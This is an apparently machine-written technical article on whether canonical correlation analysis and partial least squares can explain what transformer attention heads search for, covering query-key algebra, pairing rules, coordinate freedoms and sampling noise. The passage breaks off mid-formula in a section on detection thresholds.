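# Canonical correlation and partial least squares as tools for explaining what attention heads search for

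## Queries, keys, and methods that relate two sets of measurements

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and partial least squares (PLS) are statistical methods for relating two sets of measurements, such as brain scans and questionnaire answers from the same people. Each method finds weighted combinations of the variables, one from each set, that rise and fall together. Attention heads, the units of a transformer language model that carry information from one word to another, also work with two sets of numbers. A head computes a *query* for the word receiving information and a *key* for each word that might supply it. A researcher who wants to know what a head searches for could therefore treat the queries as one set and the keys as the other, and hope to find pairs of the form "a query of this kind goes with a key of that kind".

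Whether such pairs can be trusted is an open question. Nobody appears to have published a study that applies CCA or PLS, under those names, to a head's queries and keys. The evidence must therefore be indirect, drawn from algebra, sampling theory, fields that have used both methods for decades, and studies of attention that use the singular value decomposition, a closely related method.

### What an attention head computes

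A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer of the model then adds its output to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel that each layer writes to and later layers read from. The stream's contents at one token are that token's *token vector*, which has from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

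Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how a head reads the residual stream at the current position and earlier ones, determines which positions to attend to, gathers information from them, and writes the result back into the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads and what it copies are separable, with separate weights for each. Only where a head reads is relevant here.

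Let x be the token vector of the token that is looking and y the token vector of a token it might read. The head has two learned matrices, W_Q and W_K. They turn x into a query, q = W_Q x, and y into a key, k = W_K y. The *attention score* is the dot product of the two:

score(x, y) = q'k = x'W_Q'W_K y = x'Ωy

The prime marks a transpose, and Ω = W_Q'W_K is the *QK matrix*. Papers that write vectors as rows, such as *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), write this matrix as W_Q W_K'. In practice, models also divide the score by the square root of the number of entries in the query vector. The score x'Ωy is *bilinear*, meaning that if we hold one token fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the other token's numbers.

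Queries and keys are much shorter than token vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and heads of 128, the QK matrix has almost 17 million entries, but its rank is at most 128. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) states this bound for heads in general. The head therefore compares tokens along at most 128 independent dimensions, and nothing else in the stream affects the comparison.

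The last step is the *softmax*, which turns a token's scores against all the candidates into shares that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Three candidates with scores of 4, 2 and 0 get about 87%, 12% and under 2% of the attention. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the shares unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

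### One score, many possible reasons

Suppose that in the sentence "The dog buried the bone because it was bored," some head at the token "it" gives most of its attention to "dog". We know that "dog" scored higher than "bone", but the score doesn't show which properties of the two tokens produced it. The query for "it" may match keys of living things, grammatical subjects, singular nouns, the first noun in the sentence, or several of these at once. A score of 4 may be 3 for being alive plus 1 for being a subject, or 6 for being alive minus 2 for being far away. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, that the dot product is a single number and so doesn't show how the two tokens interact.

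To explain why "it" attends to "dog", we can look for a direction on the query side and a matching direction on the key side that together produce this attention. We call the two a *direction pair*. The query direction ought to describe what the head searches for, and the key direction what the key provides.

There is good reason to expect more than one such pair per score. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) decomposed attention scores in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote each token vector as a sum of *features*, directions that stand for properties of the token, plus a remainder. Because the score is bilinear, it then becomes a sum of terms, each with one query-side component and one key-side component. One prompt mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends at "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". Two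 pairs of features contributed to the attention behind this: a "Mary" feature in the query with a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and a "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the query with the same feature in the key. Combining the query feature from one pair with the key feature from the other contributed little. The heads also tended to attend to names, whatever the query. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification.

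They add some cautions that apply to any attempt to explain scores. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to the tokens' positions, so a single fixed Ω no longer gives the whole score. Normalization steps between the residual stream and the head need a separate adjustment. The softmax also makes each token's weight depend on how its score compares with the others. Both "dog" and "bone" are singular nouns, so a match on "singular noun" may add a great deal to both scores without explaining why the head attended more to "dog".

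### Cross-covariance and the singular value decomposition

CCA and PLS work on a table of observations. For a head, the natural observation is a *token pair*, meaning one query token and one key token. Each of n pairs contributes its query-side vector as a row of a matrix X and its key-side vector as the matching row of a matrix Y. We then subtract each column's mean. X and Y are the two *views*, and they may hold queries and keys or the longer token vectors from which the head computes them.

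The variance of a variable is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their distances from their means, and their correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which confines it to the range from −1 to 1. For whole views these quantities become matrices:

Sxx = X'X/(n−1),  Syy = Y'Y/(n−1),  Sxy = X'Y/(n−1)

The matrices Sxx and Syy hold the variances and covariances within each view. Sxy is the *cross-covariance*, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of the i-th number on the query side with the j-th number on the key side. If we project the query-side observations onto a direction a and the key-side observations onto a direction b, the projections Xa have variance a'Sxx a, the projections Yb have variance b'Syy b, and the covariance between them is a'Sxy b.

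The QK matrix, Ω, consists of trained weights, so it stays the same whatever text the model reads. Sxy is easy to confuse with Ω because both have the query side along one edge and the key side along the other, but Sxy summarizes which query-side vectors occurred with which key-side vectors in some body of text. It therefore changes with the text and with the rule for choosing token pairs.

The tool that extracts direction pairs from such a grid is the *singular value decomposition* (SVD). It writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces,

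M = δ₁u₁v₁' + δ₂u₂v₂' + … + δᵣuᵣvᵣ'

where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors on one side, the v's are perpendicular unit vectors on the other, and the strengths δ, the *singular values*, run from largest to smallest. Lafaye de Micheaux, Liquet and Sutton (2017), in *A Unified Parallel Algorithm for Regularized Group PLS Scalable to Big Data*, list the properties that make it useful here. Keeping only the first k pieces gives the closest possible approximation to M by a matrix of rank k, in the least-squares sense. And the vectors are unique up to sign: u₁ and v₁ may both flip, which leaves their product unchanged. That uniqueness does need a condition. If two singular values are equal, the two pairs that belong to them can rotate into each other freely, and no particular pair is the right one. When two singular values are merely close, a little noise in the data has much the same effect.

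### Canonical correlation analysis

Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, named the matched variables in CCA and gave the method its statistical form. His examples include marksmen firing side by side in the same wind, and mental test scores paired with bodily measurements of the same people. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the method's geometry to Camille Jordan's work of 1875 and show that canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between two subspaces.

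CCA looks for the directions a and b that make the correlation between projections as large as possible:

maximize corr(Xa, Yb) = a'Sxy b / √(a'Sxx a · b'Syy b)

Having found the first pair, it looks for a second with the highest correlation among projections that are uncorrelated with the first ones, and so on down. One decomposition delivers all the pairs together. First *whiten* each view: multiply X by Sxx^(−1/2) and Y by Syy^(−1/2), after which every direction in a view has variance one and no two variables in it are correlated. Among whitened variables a covariance is already a correlation, so it is enough to take the SVD of the whitened cross-covariance,

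Sxx^(−1/2) Sxy Syy^(−1/2)

The singular values of Sxx^(−1/2) Sxy Syy^(−1/2) are the canonical correlations. Multiplying its left singular vectors by Sxx^(−1/2) and its right singular vectors by Syy^(−1/2) gives directions in the original data, which are generally not perpendicular.

Hotelling wanted relations that stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of either set. For example, if one researcher records shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown, and another records shoulder height and full stature, both should find the same relation to a third set of measurements. CCA has this property because whitening removes the scale and correlations within each set. However, whitening requires inverting Sxx and Syy, which is impossible if some variables in a set are exact linear combinations of others and unstable if they nearly are.

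### Partial least squares

PLS comes from the economist and statistician Herman Wold, who published the first versions in 1966. The name has since spread over a whole family of methods. *A little bit about Partial Least Squares*, a history of the family, traces one branch to Herman Wold, who modelled systems of several linked sets of variables, and another to his son Svante, who took the idea into chemistry as a regression technique. The version that belongs beside CCA is PLS-SVD, which some authors call PLS correlation. It maximizes covariance, with the directions held to unit length:

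maximize cov(Xa, Yb) = a'Sxy b, with a'a = b'b = 1

The answer is the SVD of Sxy as it stands, with no whitening.

Rosipal and Krämer (2006), in *Overview and Recent Advances in Partial Least Squares*, put the difference between the two methods into one line:

cov(Xa, Yb)² = var(Xa) · corr(Xa, Yb)² · var(Yb)

PLS weighs both correlation and variance, while CCA ignores variance. A ridge penalty on the variances gives methods that lie in between. For example, suppose two views have two variables each. The first variable in each view has a standard deviation of 10, and these two correlate at 0.3. The second in each has a standard deviation of 1, and these two correlate at 0.9. All other correlations are zero. PLS ranks the first pair higher because its cross-covariance is 30, compared with 0.9 for the second, while CCA ranks the second pair higher because its correlation is larger.

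Both rankings are valid, but the choice between them matters for a head. The attention score is a dot product of raw queries and keys, so a property with a large variance can change scores a great deal, which is a reason to use PLS. But a property may also vary widely in token vectors without the head using it. Brain researchers usually avoid the problem of units by rescaling every variable to a standard deviation of one before they run PLS, as McIntosh (2021) does in *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses*. Rescaling is more of a problem for a head because it discards magnitudes that the attention score depends on.

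PLS regression, which is what most software and most search results mean by "PLS", is a different method. Abdi's *Partial Least Square Regression* (2007) describes its purpose as predicting one set of variables from another. Lafaye de Micheaux and colleagues show that it finds the same first pair of directions as the symmetric versions that maximize covariance, but that later pairs differ. After each pair, every algorithm removes what it has already explained. PLS regression removes the predictor's projections from both sets, so its later pairs depend on which set the analyst called the predictor. In an attention head, neither the query nor the key is the predictor of the other, so "PLS" from here on means the symmetric PLS-SVD.

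All of these methods are linear, and each has extensions. Kernel versions first map the data into a space of nonlinear functions of the original variables. Deep versions pass each view through a neural network, and the networks are trained to make their outputs correlate. Multi-set versions relate three or more views, which might suit a comparison of several heads. The kernel and deep versions fit attention poorly because a head compares linear projections of two token vectors. A nonlinear method could find a relation between query tokens and key tokens that the head cannot compute.

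### Weights, projections and loadings

Both methods return several quantities for each pair of directions, and authors name them differently. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) uses *weights* for the entries of a and b, *scores* for the projected values Xa and Yb (one per observation), and *loadings* for the correlations between these projected values and each original variable. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn against confusing canonical vectors, which are the weights, with canonical variables, which are the projected values. Rosipal and Krämer use *loading* to mean a regression coefficient. Because "scores" could also mean attention scores, "projections" is the safer word for Xa and Yb.

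Weights and loadings can differ considerably. Suppose two variables in a view are near copies of each other. CCA may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one, because it uses the small difference between them, even though their loadings are almost the same. A CCA weight measures what a variable adds once the others in its view are accounted for, an adjustment that PLS does not make. McIntosh notes that publications commonly report both weights and loadings when correlations within a view are high.

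The individual numbers in a query have no names, unlike the variables in brain imaging studies, such as the thickness of a region of cortex or the answer to a question about worry. To interpret a direction on the query side, a researcher has to look at the tokens whose queries project furthest along it, or compare it with features identified by other means.

### Three standards for a direction pair

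Both methods return pairs of directions even in data where queries and keys are unrelated. The number of pairs equals the rank of the cross-covariance matrix, so a head with queries and keys of length 128 will ordinarily yield 128 pairs. Each candidate pair therefore needs three separate checks before we accept it.

A pair is *stable* if fresh data from the same source give it again. Helmer and colleagues define stability as reliable estimates across independent collections of observations, and for weights they measure it by the cosine similarity between the weight vectors from separate samples. The *Overview* of gemmr, a software package for planning such studies, demonstrates severe instability using 20 observations, with two variables on one side and three on the other. CCA on random subsets of six observations gave a first correlation of almost exactly 1 nearly every time. With subsets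 of 12 the correlation dropped, but the weight vectors still pointed in every possible direction, depending on the subset. A statistically significant pair can also be unstable. In data on more than 9,000 children, *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* reports a leading pair between cortical thickness and behaviour problems that was significant at p < .001 but not consistently stable or reproducible. Stability is necessary but not sufficient, since a biased method can return the same wrong direction every time.

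A pair of directions is *meaningful* if the properties used to describe it hold on unseen text. Suppose the queries that project furthest along one direction all belong to pronouns, and the keys that project furthest along its partner all belong to animals. The hypothesis "pronoun seeks animal" then predicts that, in new sentences, pronouns will project far along the first direction and animals, but not bones, will project far along the second. A label based only on the ten top tokens may fit no others. A harder problem is that people decide what counts as a property, and Lee and colleagues point out that a human-defined feature need not match the unit in which the model represents anything.

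A pair of directions is *causal* if changing it shifts attention. This standard matters more for heads than for most data analyzed with CCA, because text is full of regularities that a given head may not use. For example, adjectives tend to appear near nouns, and names near titles. If the token pairs reflect such regularities, queries and keys will covary along directions that describe English well, even on new text, while the head's attention depends on something else. An intervention can distinguish these directions from the ones the head uses. Lee and colleagues, for example, swap only the parts of two tokens' keys that lie in the directions under test and measure how much attention shifts from one token to the other, with random directions as a comparison.

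Changing where a head attends is also a narrower result than changing what the model writes. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the key side, the model stopped repeating the aunt's name from earlier in the text and offered generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads at once. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, heads in later layers compensate. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not altering, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to produce the same effect.

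## What the algebra says these methods would recover from a head

CCA and PLS need paired data. In a brain study, each person supplies one scan and one questionnaire, so the data are already paired. An attention head has no natural pairing, because it compares each query with every key it can attend to. A 1,000-token passage yields about half a million token pairs, and the researcher has to choose which pairs to include and how to weight them. That choice determines what a correlation between the two sides means, and under some choices the correlation is unrelated to attention.

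### Three rules for pairing queries with keys

The simplest rule takes every combination. Within one context (the text a model reads at one time), if every query meets every key, the cross-covariance is exactly zero:

Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ)' = [Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)] [Σⱼ (yⱼ − ȳ)]' = 0

Each bracket is a sum of deviations from a mean, so it is zero whatever the head's weights. If we pool many contexts and subtract only the overall means, the covariance between a context's average query token and its average key token remains. Recipes have food words among both their query and key tokens, and contracts have legal terms among both, so CCA would return a "food goes with food" pair even for a head that makes no use of food.

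Most language models let a token read only itself and earlier tokens, so the sum no longer splits into two brackets. Late queries are paired with keys from the whole text, while early queries are paired only with early keys. Across all allowed pairs in a long context, query position and key position have a correlation of 0.5. If token vectors contain a direction that rises steadily with position, CCA will find a pair of directions whose correlation of 0.5 comes from this restriction rather than from the head.

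A second rule weights each query-key pair by the attention it receives. Drawing one key for each query, with the head's attention weights as the probabilities, has the same effect on average. Under this rule, a correlation means that queries far along one direction tend to attend to keys far along the paired direction, which is close to the intended meaning of "query wants, key offers".

The third rule is to pick a property, average the product qk' over token pairs that share it, and subtract the average over pairs that don't. Lee and colleagues call the result the contrastive covariance. They use "covariance" informally, since they don't subtract means, but the means cancel in the subtraction if the average key is the same in both groups. The researcher creates the association by sorting the pairs, so the method shows where queries and keys carry the property, but not necessarily that the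 head uses it. On average, a match raises the score q'k by the trace of the contrastive covariance, the sum of its diagonal entries. If queries carry colour along one direction and keys carry it along a perpendicular one, the matrix is large but its trace is zero, so a match in colour doesn't change the average score. The rule suits PLS better than CCA, because CCA whitens by variances and a difference between two covariances has no obvious variances to use.

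### What attention-weighted pairs recover

The attention-weighted rule can be worked out exactly in an idealized case. Extending the calculation to CCA and PLS takes only a few lines, but no published study seems to include this step.

Let the query-side token vectors x be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Sx. Let the key-side token vectors y be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Sy, independent of x, with very many of them in each context. The score is βx'Ωy, where β is a positive number that sets how sharply the head discriminates. (It includes the usual division by the square root of the query length.) The softmax selects a key with probability proportional to e raised to its score, so the density of selected keys is the original density times that factor:

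exp(−½ y'Sy⁻¹y + βx'Ωy)

Completing the square shows that this is again a Gaussian, with the same covariance Sy and a mean of βSyΩ'x. In other words, the selected key is

y* = βSyΩ'x + noise,

where the noise has covariance Sy and is independent of the query. This first step is a known result. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, use an equivalent lemma: given an infinitely long Gaussian prompt, a softmax head's output is a linear function of the query plus a constant.

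The covariance between query and selected key follows at once:

Cov(x, y*) = βSxΩSy

PLS takes the SVD of this matrix. For CCA we whiten both sides. Define

M = Sx^(1/2) Ω Sy^(1/2)

and let M have singular values s with singular vectors u and v. We can whiten the query by Sx^(−1/2) and the selected key by Sy^(−1/2), the scaling that gave keys unit variance before selection. Along one pair of singular vectors, the key's projection is then βs times the query's projection, plus noise of variance one. The query's projection also has variance one, so the correlation is

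βs / √(1 + β²s²)

and these are the canonical correlations. The three methods therefore decompose three related matrices. An SVD of the weights decomposes Ω, CCA decomposes M, which multiplies Ω by the square root of each side's covariance, and PLS decomposes SxΩSy, which multiplies it by the full covariances.

The difference can change which pair comes first. Suppose a head compares three independent properties, A, B and C, each along its own axis. Each property has the same variance on the query side as on the key side, and β is 0.1.

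| Property | Weight in Ω | Variance in each view | Strength in M | Canonical correlation | PLS strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.77 | 3.6 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.71 | 10 |

A ranks first by the weights, B by CCA and C by PLS. CCA's ranking has the clearest meaning here because it orders the pairs by how much they contribute to the variance of the scores. Over all combinations of query and key, that variance is the sum of β²s² over the pairs, with A contributing 0.81, B 1.44 and C 1.00. PLS overstates C because it multiplies by the variance of each side, while the score scales only with each side's standard deviation.

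In this model, queries and keys are unrelated until the head selects, and become correlated only among the pairs it selects. The correlations that CCA finds therefore restate the head's weights, scaled by how much each property varies in the text. The scaling is useful because Ω may have a large singular value for a property that hardly varies in real text, and an SVD of the weights alone would rank that property highly. But the calculation gives no reason to expect CCA or PLS to reveal a preference that the weights and the two covariances don't already contain.

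With very many keys, replacing the randomly drawn key with the attention-weighted average key leaves the cross-covariance unchanged but stops CCA from ranking the pairs. The average is then exactly βSyΩ'x, with no noise left, so every pair with a nonzero s has a canonical correlation of 1, however weakly the head uses it.

### How far the idealized case reaches

Real contexts are finite. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, show that attention over n tokens approaches its infinite-token limit with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, but the constant in front grows exponentially with the size of the query vectors considered. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) gives a rough threshold for Gaussian scores. Attention collapses onto the single top-scoring token once the scale of the scores is far above √(log n), or about 2.6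 for a context of 1,000 tokens. The formula therefore doesn't cover heads that attend sharply to one token, which are often the heads people most want to explain.

The assumption that keys are Gaussian matters less. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, relax it to elliptical distributions, which have a Gaussian's shape but may have heavier or lighter tails. The average attended token is still SyΩ'x times a factor that depends on the query. Clustering changes the result more. According to *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), when tokens come from several Gaussian clusters, attention blends a separate linear map for each cluster in proportions that depend on the query, and in some regions it effectively selects one cluster.

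Part of the result survives even then. If the queries are Gaussian and independent of the keys, the cross-covariance is

βSxΩS̄

for any set of keys, of any size. Here S̄ is the covariance of the keys weighted by one query's attention, averaged over queries. This follows from Stein's identity, by which the covariance between a Gaussian vector and a function of it equals Sx times the function's average derivative. The derivative of the average attended key is βΩ times the attention-weighted covariance. So the weights still sit in the middle of the matrix that PLS decomposes, but S̄ can look quite different from Sy. A query that gives all its attention to one key adds nothing to S̄, which means that S̄ reflects mainly the properties on which the head's attention is divided.

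Independence is the least realistic assumption, because the tokens in a passage share a topic. Suppose that each context has its own mean key μ, which may be related to its queries, and that the keys scatter around μ with covariance S. The cross-covariance becomes

Cov(x, y*) = Cov(x, μ) + βSxΩS

The first term describes the text and the second describes the head. The all-pairs rule, which ignores attention, recovers exactly the first term. A researcher can therefore remove that term by subtracting, for each query, the unweighted average of the keys that query could have read. This should also remove much of the spurious correlation between positions.

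### Coordinates that leave the scores unchanged

So far the two views have been token vectors. Running CCA or PLS on the much shorter queries and keys is cheaper, but it raises a difficulty. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every query q by Aq, and replace every key k by (A⁻¹)'k. Then

(Aq)'(A⁻¹)'k = q'k

and every attention score is the same as before. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out that this also holds for heads with bias terms, the constants that some models add to queries and keys, if A transforms them too. The individual numbers in a query are therefore partly arbitrary, in the way that a price can be in pounds or pence provided the rest of the sum changes to match. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a theorem that, apart from degenerate cases, a layer has only two other freedoms of this kind: the order of its heads,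 and a similar change of coordinates in what the heads copy.

Whitening makes CCA immune to this basis freedom, so the canonical correlations and the projections of each token stay the same. PLS has no such protection, because the cross-covariance C of queries and keys turns into ACA⁻¹, which generally has different singular values. For example, take

C = [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]] and A = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]

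In the original coordinates, the first pair accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80 of the total squared strength. In the new coordinates, the cross-covariance is [[1, −1], [0, 0.5]], with singular values of about 1.46 and 0.34, and the first pair's share rises to about 0.95. The leading query direction also turns by about 60 degrees and the leading key direction by about 19, when both are translated back into the original coordinates. A researcher would describe two different heads, one with two moderately important pairs and one with a single dominant pair, although their attention is identical. If the original queries and keys have uncorrelated entries with a variance of 2, CCA gives correlations of 0.5 and 0.25 in both coordinate systems.

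*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lists which common measurements depend on such choices. The lengths, cosines and principal components of queries and keys all do. Subspaces of the token vectors do not, because A acts only after the head has computed queries and keys, so it is better to run PLS on token vectors. CCA does not depend on these choices, but two popular adjustments to it do. SVCCA, a method for comparing neural networks, first discards directions with little variance, and Yao and colleagues note that the CCA step cannot restore them. A ridge penalty adds the same constant to every variance in whatever coordinates the head happens to have, so its effect depends on those coordinates.

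Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular trained model is a fact about that model, but they argue that anyone who makes a broader claim must first show that the geometry is stable across training runs. They also give an example of a similarity measure that doesn't depend on the choice of A. It compares two keys by averaging, over many queries, the squared difference between the scores they receive.

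Rotary position embeddings restrict which changes of coordinates leave the scores unchanged. They divide each query and key into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as a point in a plane, and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. A change of coordinates A then preserves the scores only if it commutes with all these rotations. Tran and colleagues prove that, for the query-key comparison, this leaves only a separate rotation and rescaling of each plane. For a head of length 128, this reduces the number of free parameters in A from 16,384 to 128.

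This still affects PLS. If A stretches the queries by a factor of 3 in one plane and leaves another unchanged, the cross-covariance between queries in the first plane and keys in the second triples, while that between queries in the second and keys in the first shrinks to a third. Only relations within a single plane keep their strength, so PLS strengths on the queries and keys of a rotary model remain partly arbitrary unless every relation stays within its own plane.

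### Centring keys and centring queries

Both methods start by subtracting means. For the keys, this doesn't change the attention weights. Subtracting a vector c from every key in a context changes the score from q'k to q'k − q'c, and the softmax cancels q'c because it is the same for every key a given query is compared with. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, checked this in trained models by overwriting the bias that each head adds to its keys. With random numbers between −5 and 5 in place of the key biases, models based on RoBERTa-large kept exactly the same accuracy, 96.4% on a sentiment task and 90.6% on a test of logical inference. Replacing the query biases in the same way lowered these figures to 70.1% and 41.0%.

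In a model with rotary embeddings, the subtraction has to come after the rotation. If we subtract a constant before the rotation, the rotation turns that constant by a different angle at each position, so subtracting it no longer shifts all the scores equally.

Centring the queries changes the score from q'k to q'k − c'k, where c is now the average query. The lost term c'k differs from key to key and is the head's preference for some keys over others regardless of the query. In the Gaussian model above, a nonzero average query shifts the average selected key but does not change the cross-covariance, so neither CCA nor PLS would show this preference.

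Such preferences can dominate a head. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. In the deeper layers, almost every query attends to the same few patches, which appear as near-vertical lines in the attention maps. Herr and colleagues then gave each head a learned number for each token, which is added to that token's score for every query. After further training, this number came to approximate the token's average score across queries, and more closely in deeper layers. They connect the pattern with attention sinks in language models, tokens that draw a large share of attention largely regardless of content. For a head like this, CCA might return direction pairs that explain only the small remainder of its behaviour. A researcher can easily fix this by reporting the scores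 of the average query as a separate component beside the pairs.

### Pairs of equal strength

Suppose a head matches colour with colour and shape with shape, equally strongly. Write c and h for the query's colour and shape, c* and h* for the key's, and let all four have the same variance and colour be uncorrelated with shape. Then the score is

cc* + hh* = ½(c + h)(c* + h*) + ½(c − h)(c* − h*)

The left side has a colour pair and a shape pair. The right side has two mixed pairs but gives the same score for every query and key. All three decompositions therefore have tied singular values, which do not determine a unique choice of pairs. The data do determine the two-dimensional query and key subspaces and how points in one correspond to points in the other.

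Ties may be common. A head that finds exact matches, such as an earlier occurrence of the current word, may need to compare many properties with similar strength. Ranking by correlation also creates near-ties among strong pairs, because a correlation can't exceed 1. If βs is 3 for one pair and 6 for another, the second pair is twice as strong, but their CCA correlations are 0.95 and 0.99.

Even pairs with clearly different strengths may not be meaningful, because CCA requires its projections to be uncorrelated and PLS requires its directions to be perpendicular. If colour and shape are correlated in the text, as they are for fruit, CCA cannot return one pure colour pair and one pure shape pair, even if the head treats the two properties separately.

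### Claims that attention is itself PLS or kernel PCA

A few papers go further and identify attention with one of these classical methods. If they were right, there would be little need to run CCA or PLS on a head, because its weights would already be the answer. *PLS in the Mirror of Self-Attention* (You, 2026), a short note with no experiments, casts PLS as a linearized form of self-attention. Both methods project two sets of vectors and multiply the results, but PLS picks perpendicular directions that maximize covariance in paired data, whereas training picks a head's weights to help the whole model predict. The note replaces the covariance objective with a squared prediction error and describes the two as equivalent. They are equivalent only if the length of the prediction is fixed, since |WX − Y|² also contains the term |WX|². The note offers an analogy, and gives no reason to think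 that a trained head's directions solve a PLS problem.

*Nonlinear SVD with Asymmetric Kernels* (Tao, Tonin and colleagues, 2023) makes the link more carefully. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two items, and most kernel methods require it to be symmetric. Attention is not symmetric, because "it" may attend strongly to "dog" without "dog" attending strongly to "it". The paper therefore uses two feature maps, one for each side of the comparison, and shows that the SVD of the table of similarities solves the resulting problem.

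If the similarity is the attention score q'k, their approach amounts to decomposing M. When the table of scores for n queries and m keys is centred over both queries and keys and divided by √(nm), its singular values are the same s that determine the canonical correlations in the Gaussian model. Its singular vectors give each token's relative projection along the CCA directions. A researcher can therefore get these pairs of directions from the raw scores without choosing any token pairs.

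Teo and Nguyen (2024) make the boldest claim. In *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, they argue that attention projects each query onto the principal axes of the keys, as found by kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which a set of data varies most, and kernel PCA does the same after a nonlinear mapping. The formula for this projection has the same form as a head's output, a softmax-weighted sum of *value vectors*, the vectors that a head copies from the tokens it reads. The two are equal only if the value vectors take a specific form that depends on the eigenvectors of the table of similarities between keys. The architecture doesn't require that form, but Teo and Nguyen argue that training produces it. Their evidence comes from a small vision transformer, in which the error of the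 supposed projection fell during training and the learned value vectors appeared to pass a test for being eigenvectors.

Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, computed the predicted value vectors directly and compared them with the learned ones in ten vision transformers. None of 114,000 comparisons matched within a small tolerance. Even with the columns rearranged for the best fit, the cosine similarity was at most 0.32. They also found other explanations for the original evidence. The projection error is a difference between two squared lengths, one of which stayed near 0.001 throughout training, so the error fell mainly because the head's outputs shrank. In the eigenvector test, small differences are meaningful only if the eigenvalues are large. Teo and Nguyen reported an average eigenvalue of about 40, but Sarıtaş and Yıldız obtained averages between 0.00003 and 0.00007.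 With eigenvalues that small, even eigenvectors corrupted with noise seemed to pass.

For some models, Sarıtaş and Yıldız had to standardize the keys to keep the computation stable. This changed the eigenvalues by a factor of a few at most, far too little to account for the gap. Nine language models gave similar results, although the best cosine reached 0.57 in one of them. Sarıtaş and Yıldız don't rule out that attention is another kind of projection. They contrast the kernel PCA claim with earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who related attention to asymmetric kernel SVD and added a term to the training loss that pushes a head towards the singular vectors. Ordinary training has no such term, so it doesn't guarantee that a head will line up with them.

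## What sampling theory says about chance correlations and regularization

The Gaussian model used exact covariances, but a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of token pairs, so the estimates contain noise. Because CCA searches every direction in both views for the highest correlation, it also picks up chance correlations in the noise.

### Correlation between unrelated views

Suppose we have 1,000 observations of a query and a key, each 128 numbers long, and the two are unrelated. We fix one direction on the key side, project the keys onto it, and use least squares to predict the projections from the 128 query variables. The projections form a vector in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the query variables span a 128-dimensional subspace of it. On average, 128/1,000 of a random vector's squared length lies in such a subspace, so the regression explains about 13% of the variance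 by chance, which is a correlation of 0.36. CCA also chooses the key direction that the query variables predict best, and this raises the correlation to about 0.67.

The general result concerns views of p and q variables when p, q and the number of observations n are all large. Write c1 = p/n and c2 = q/n. For independent Gaussian views, the largest squared correlation tends to

d₊ = (√(c1(1 − c2)) + √(c2(1 − c1)))²

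Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors*, give this limit together with the distribution of all the other squared correlations. These spread between d₊ and a lower limit d₋, which has the same formula with a minus sign between the two square roots. If q is the smaller view, their density is

f(x) = √((x − d₋)(d₊ − x)) / (2πc2·x(1 − x))

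When two large sets of variables are independent, their squared sample canonical correlations follow the *Wachter distribution*, which Wachter derived in 1980. Bykhovskaya and Gorin illustrate it in their review with 500 observations of two independent sets, one of 100 variables and one of 150. The formula puts the largest squared correlation at about 0.75, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86, and their simulated histogram follows the predicted curve. They warn that high sample correlations between large sets of variables do not show that the sets are related.

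With too few observations, perfect correlations are unavoidable. Two subspaces of dimensions p and q inside an n-dimensional space must share at least p + q − n dimensions, and any vector they share correlates perfectly with itself. With two views of 4,096 variables and 8,000 observations, at least 192 canonical correlations equal exactly 1 whatever the data. The gemmr demonstration described earlier, in which subsets of six observations gave correlations of almost 1, is right at this boundary, because subtracting the means leaves five dimensions and the two views have five variables in total, two in one and three in the other.

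### The detection threshold

Now suppose that the views share one real canonical correlation, ρ. CCA can detect it only if ρ² exceeds

√(c1c2/((1 − c1)(1 − c2)))

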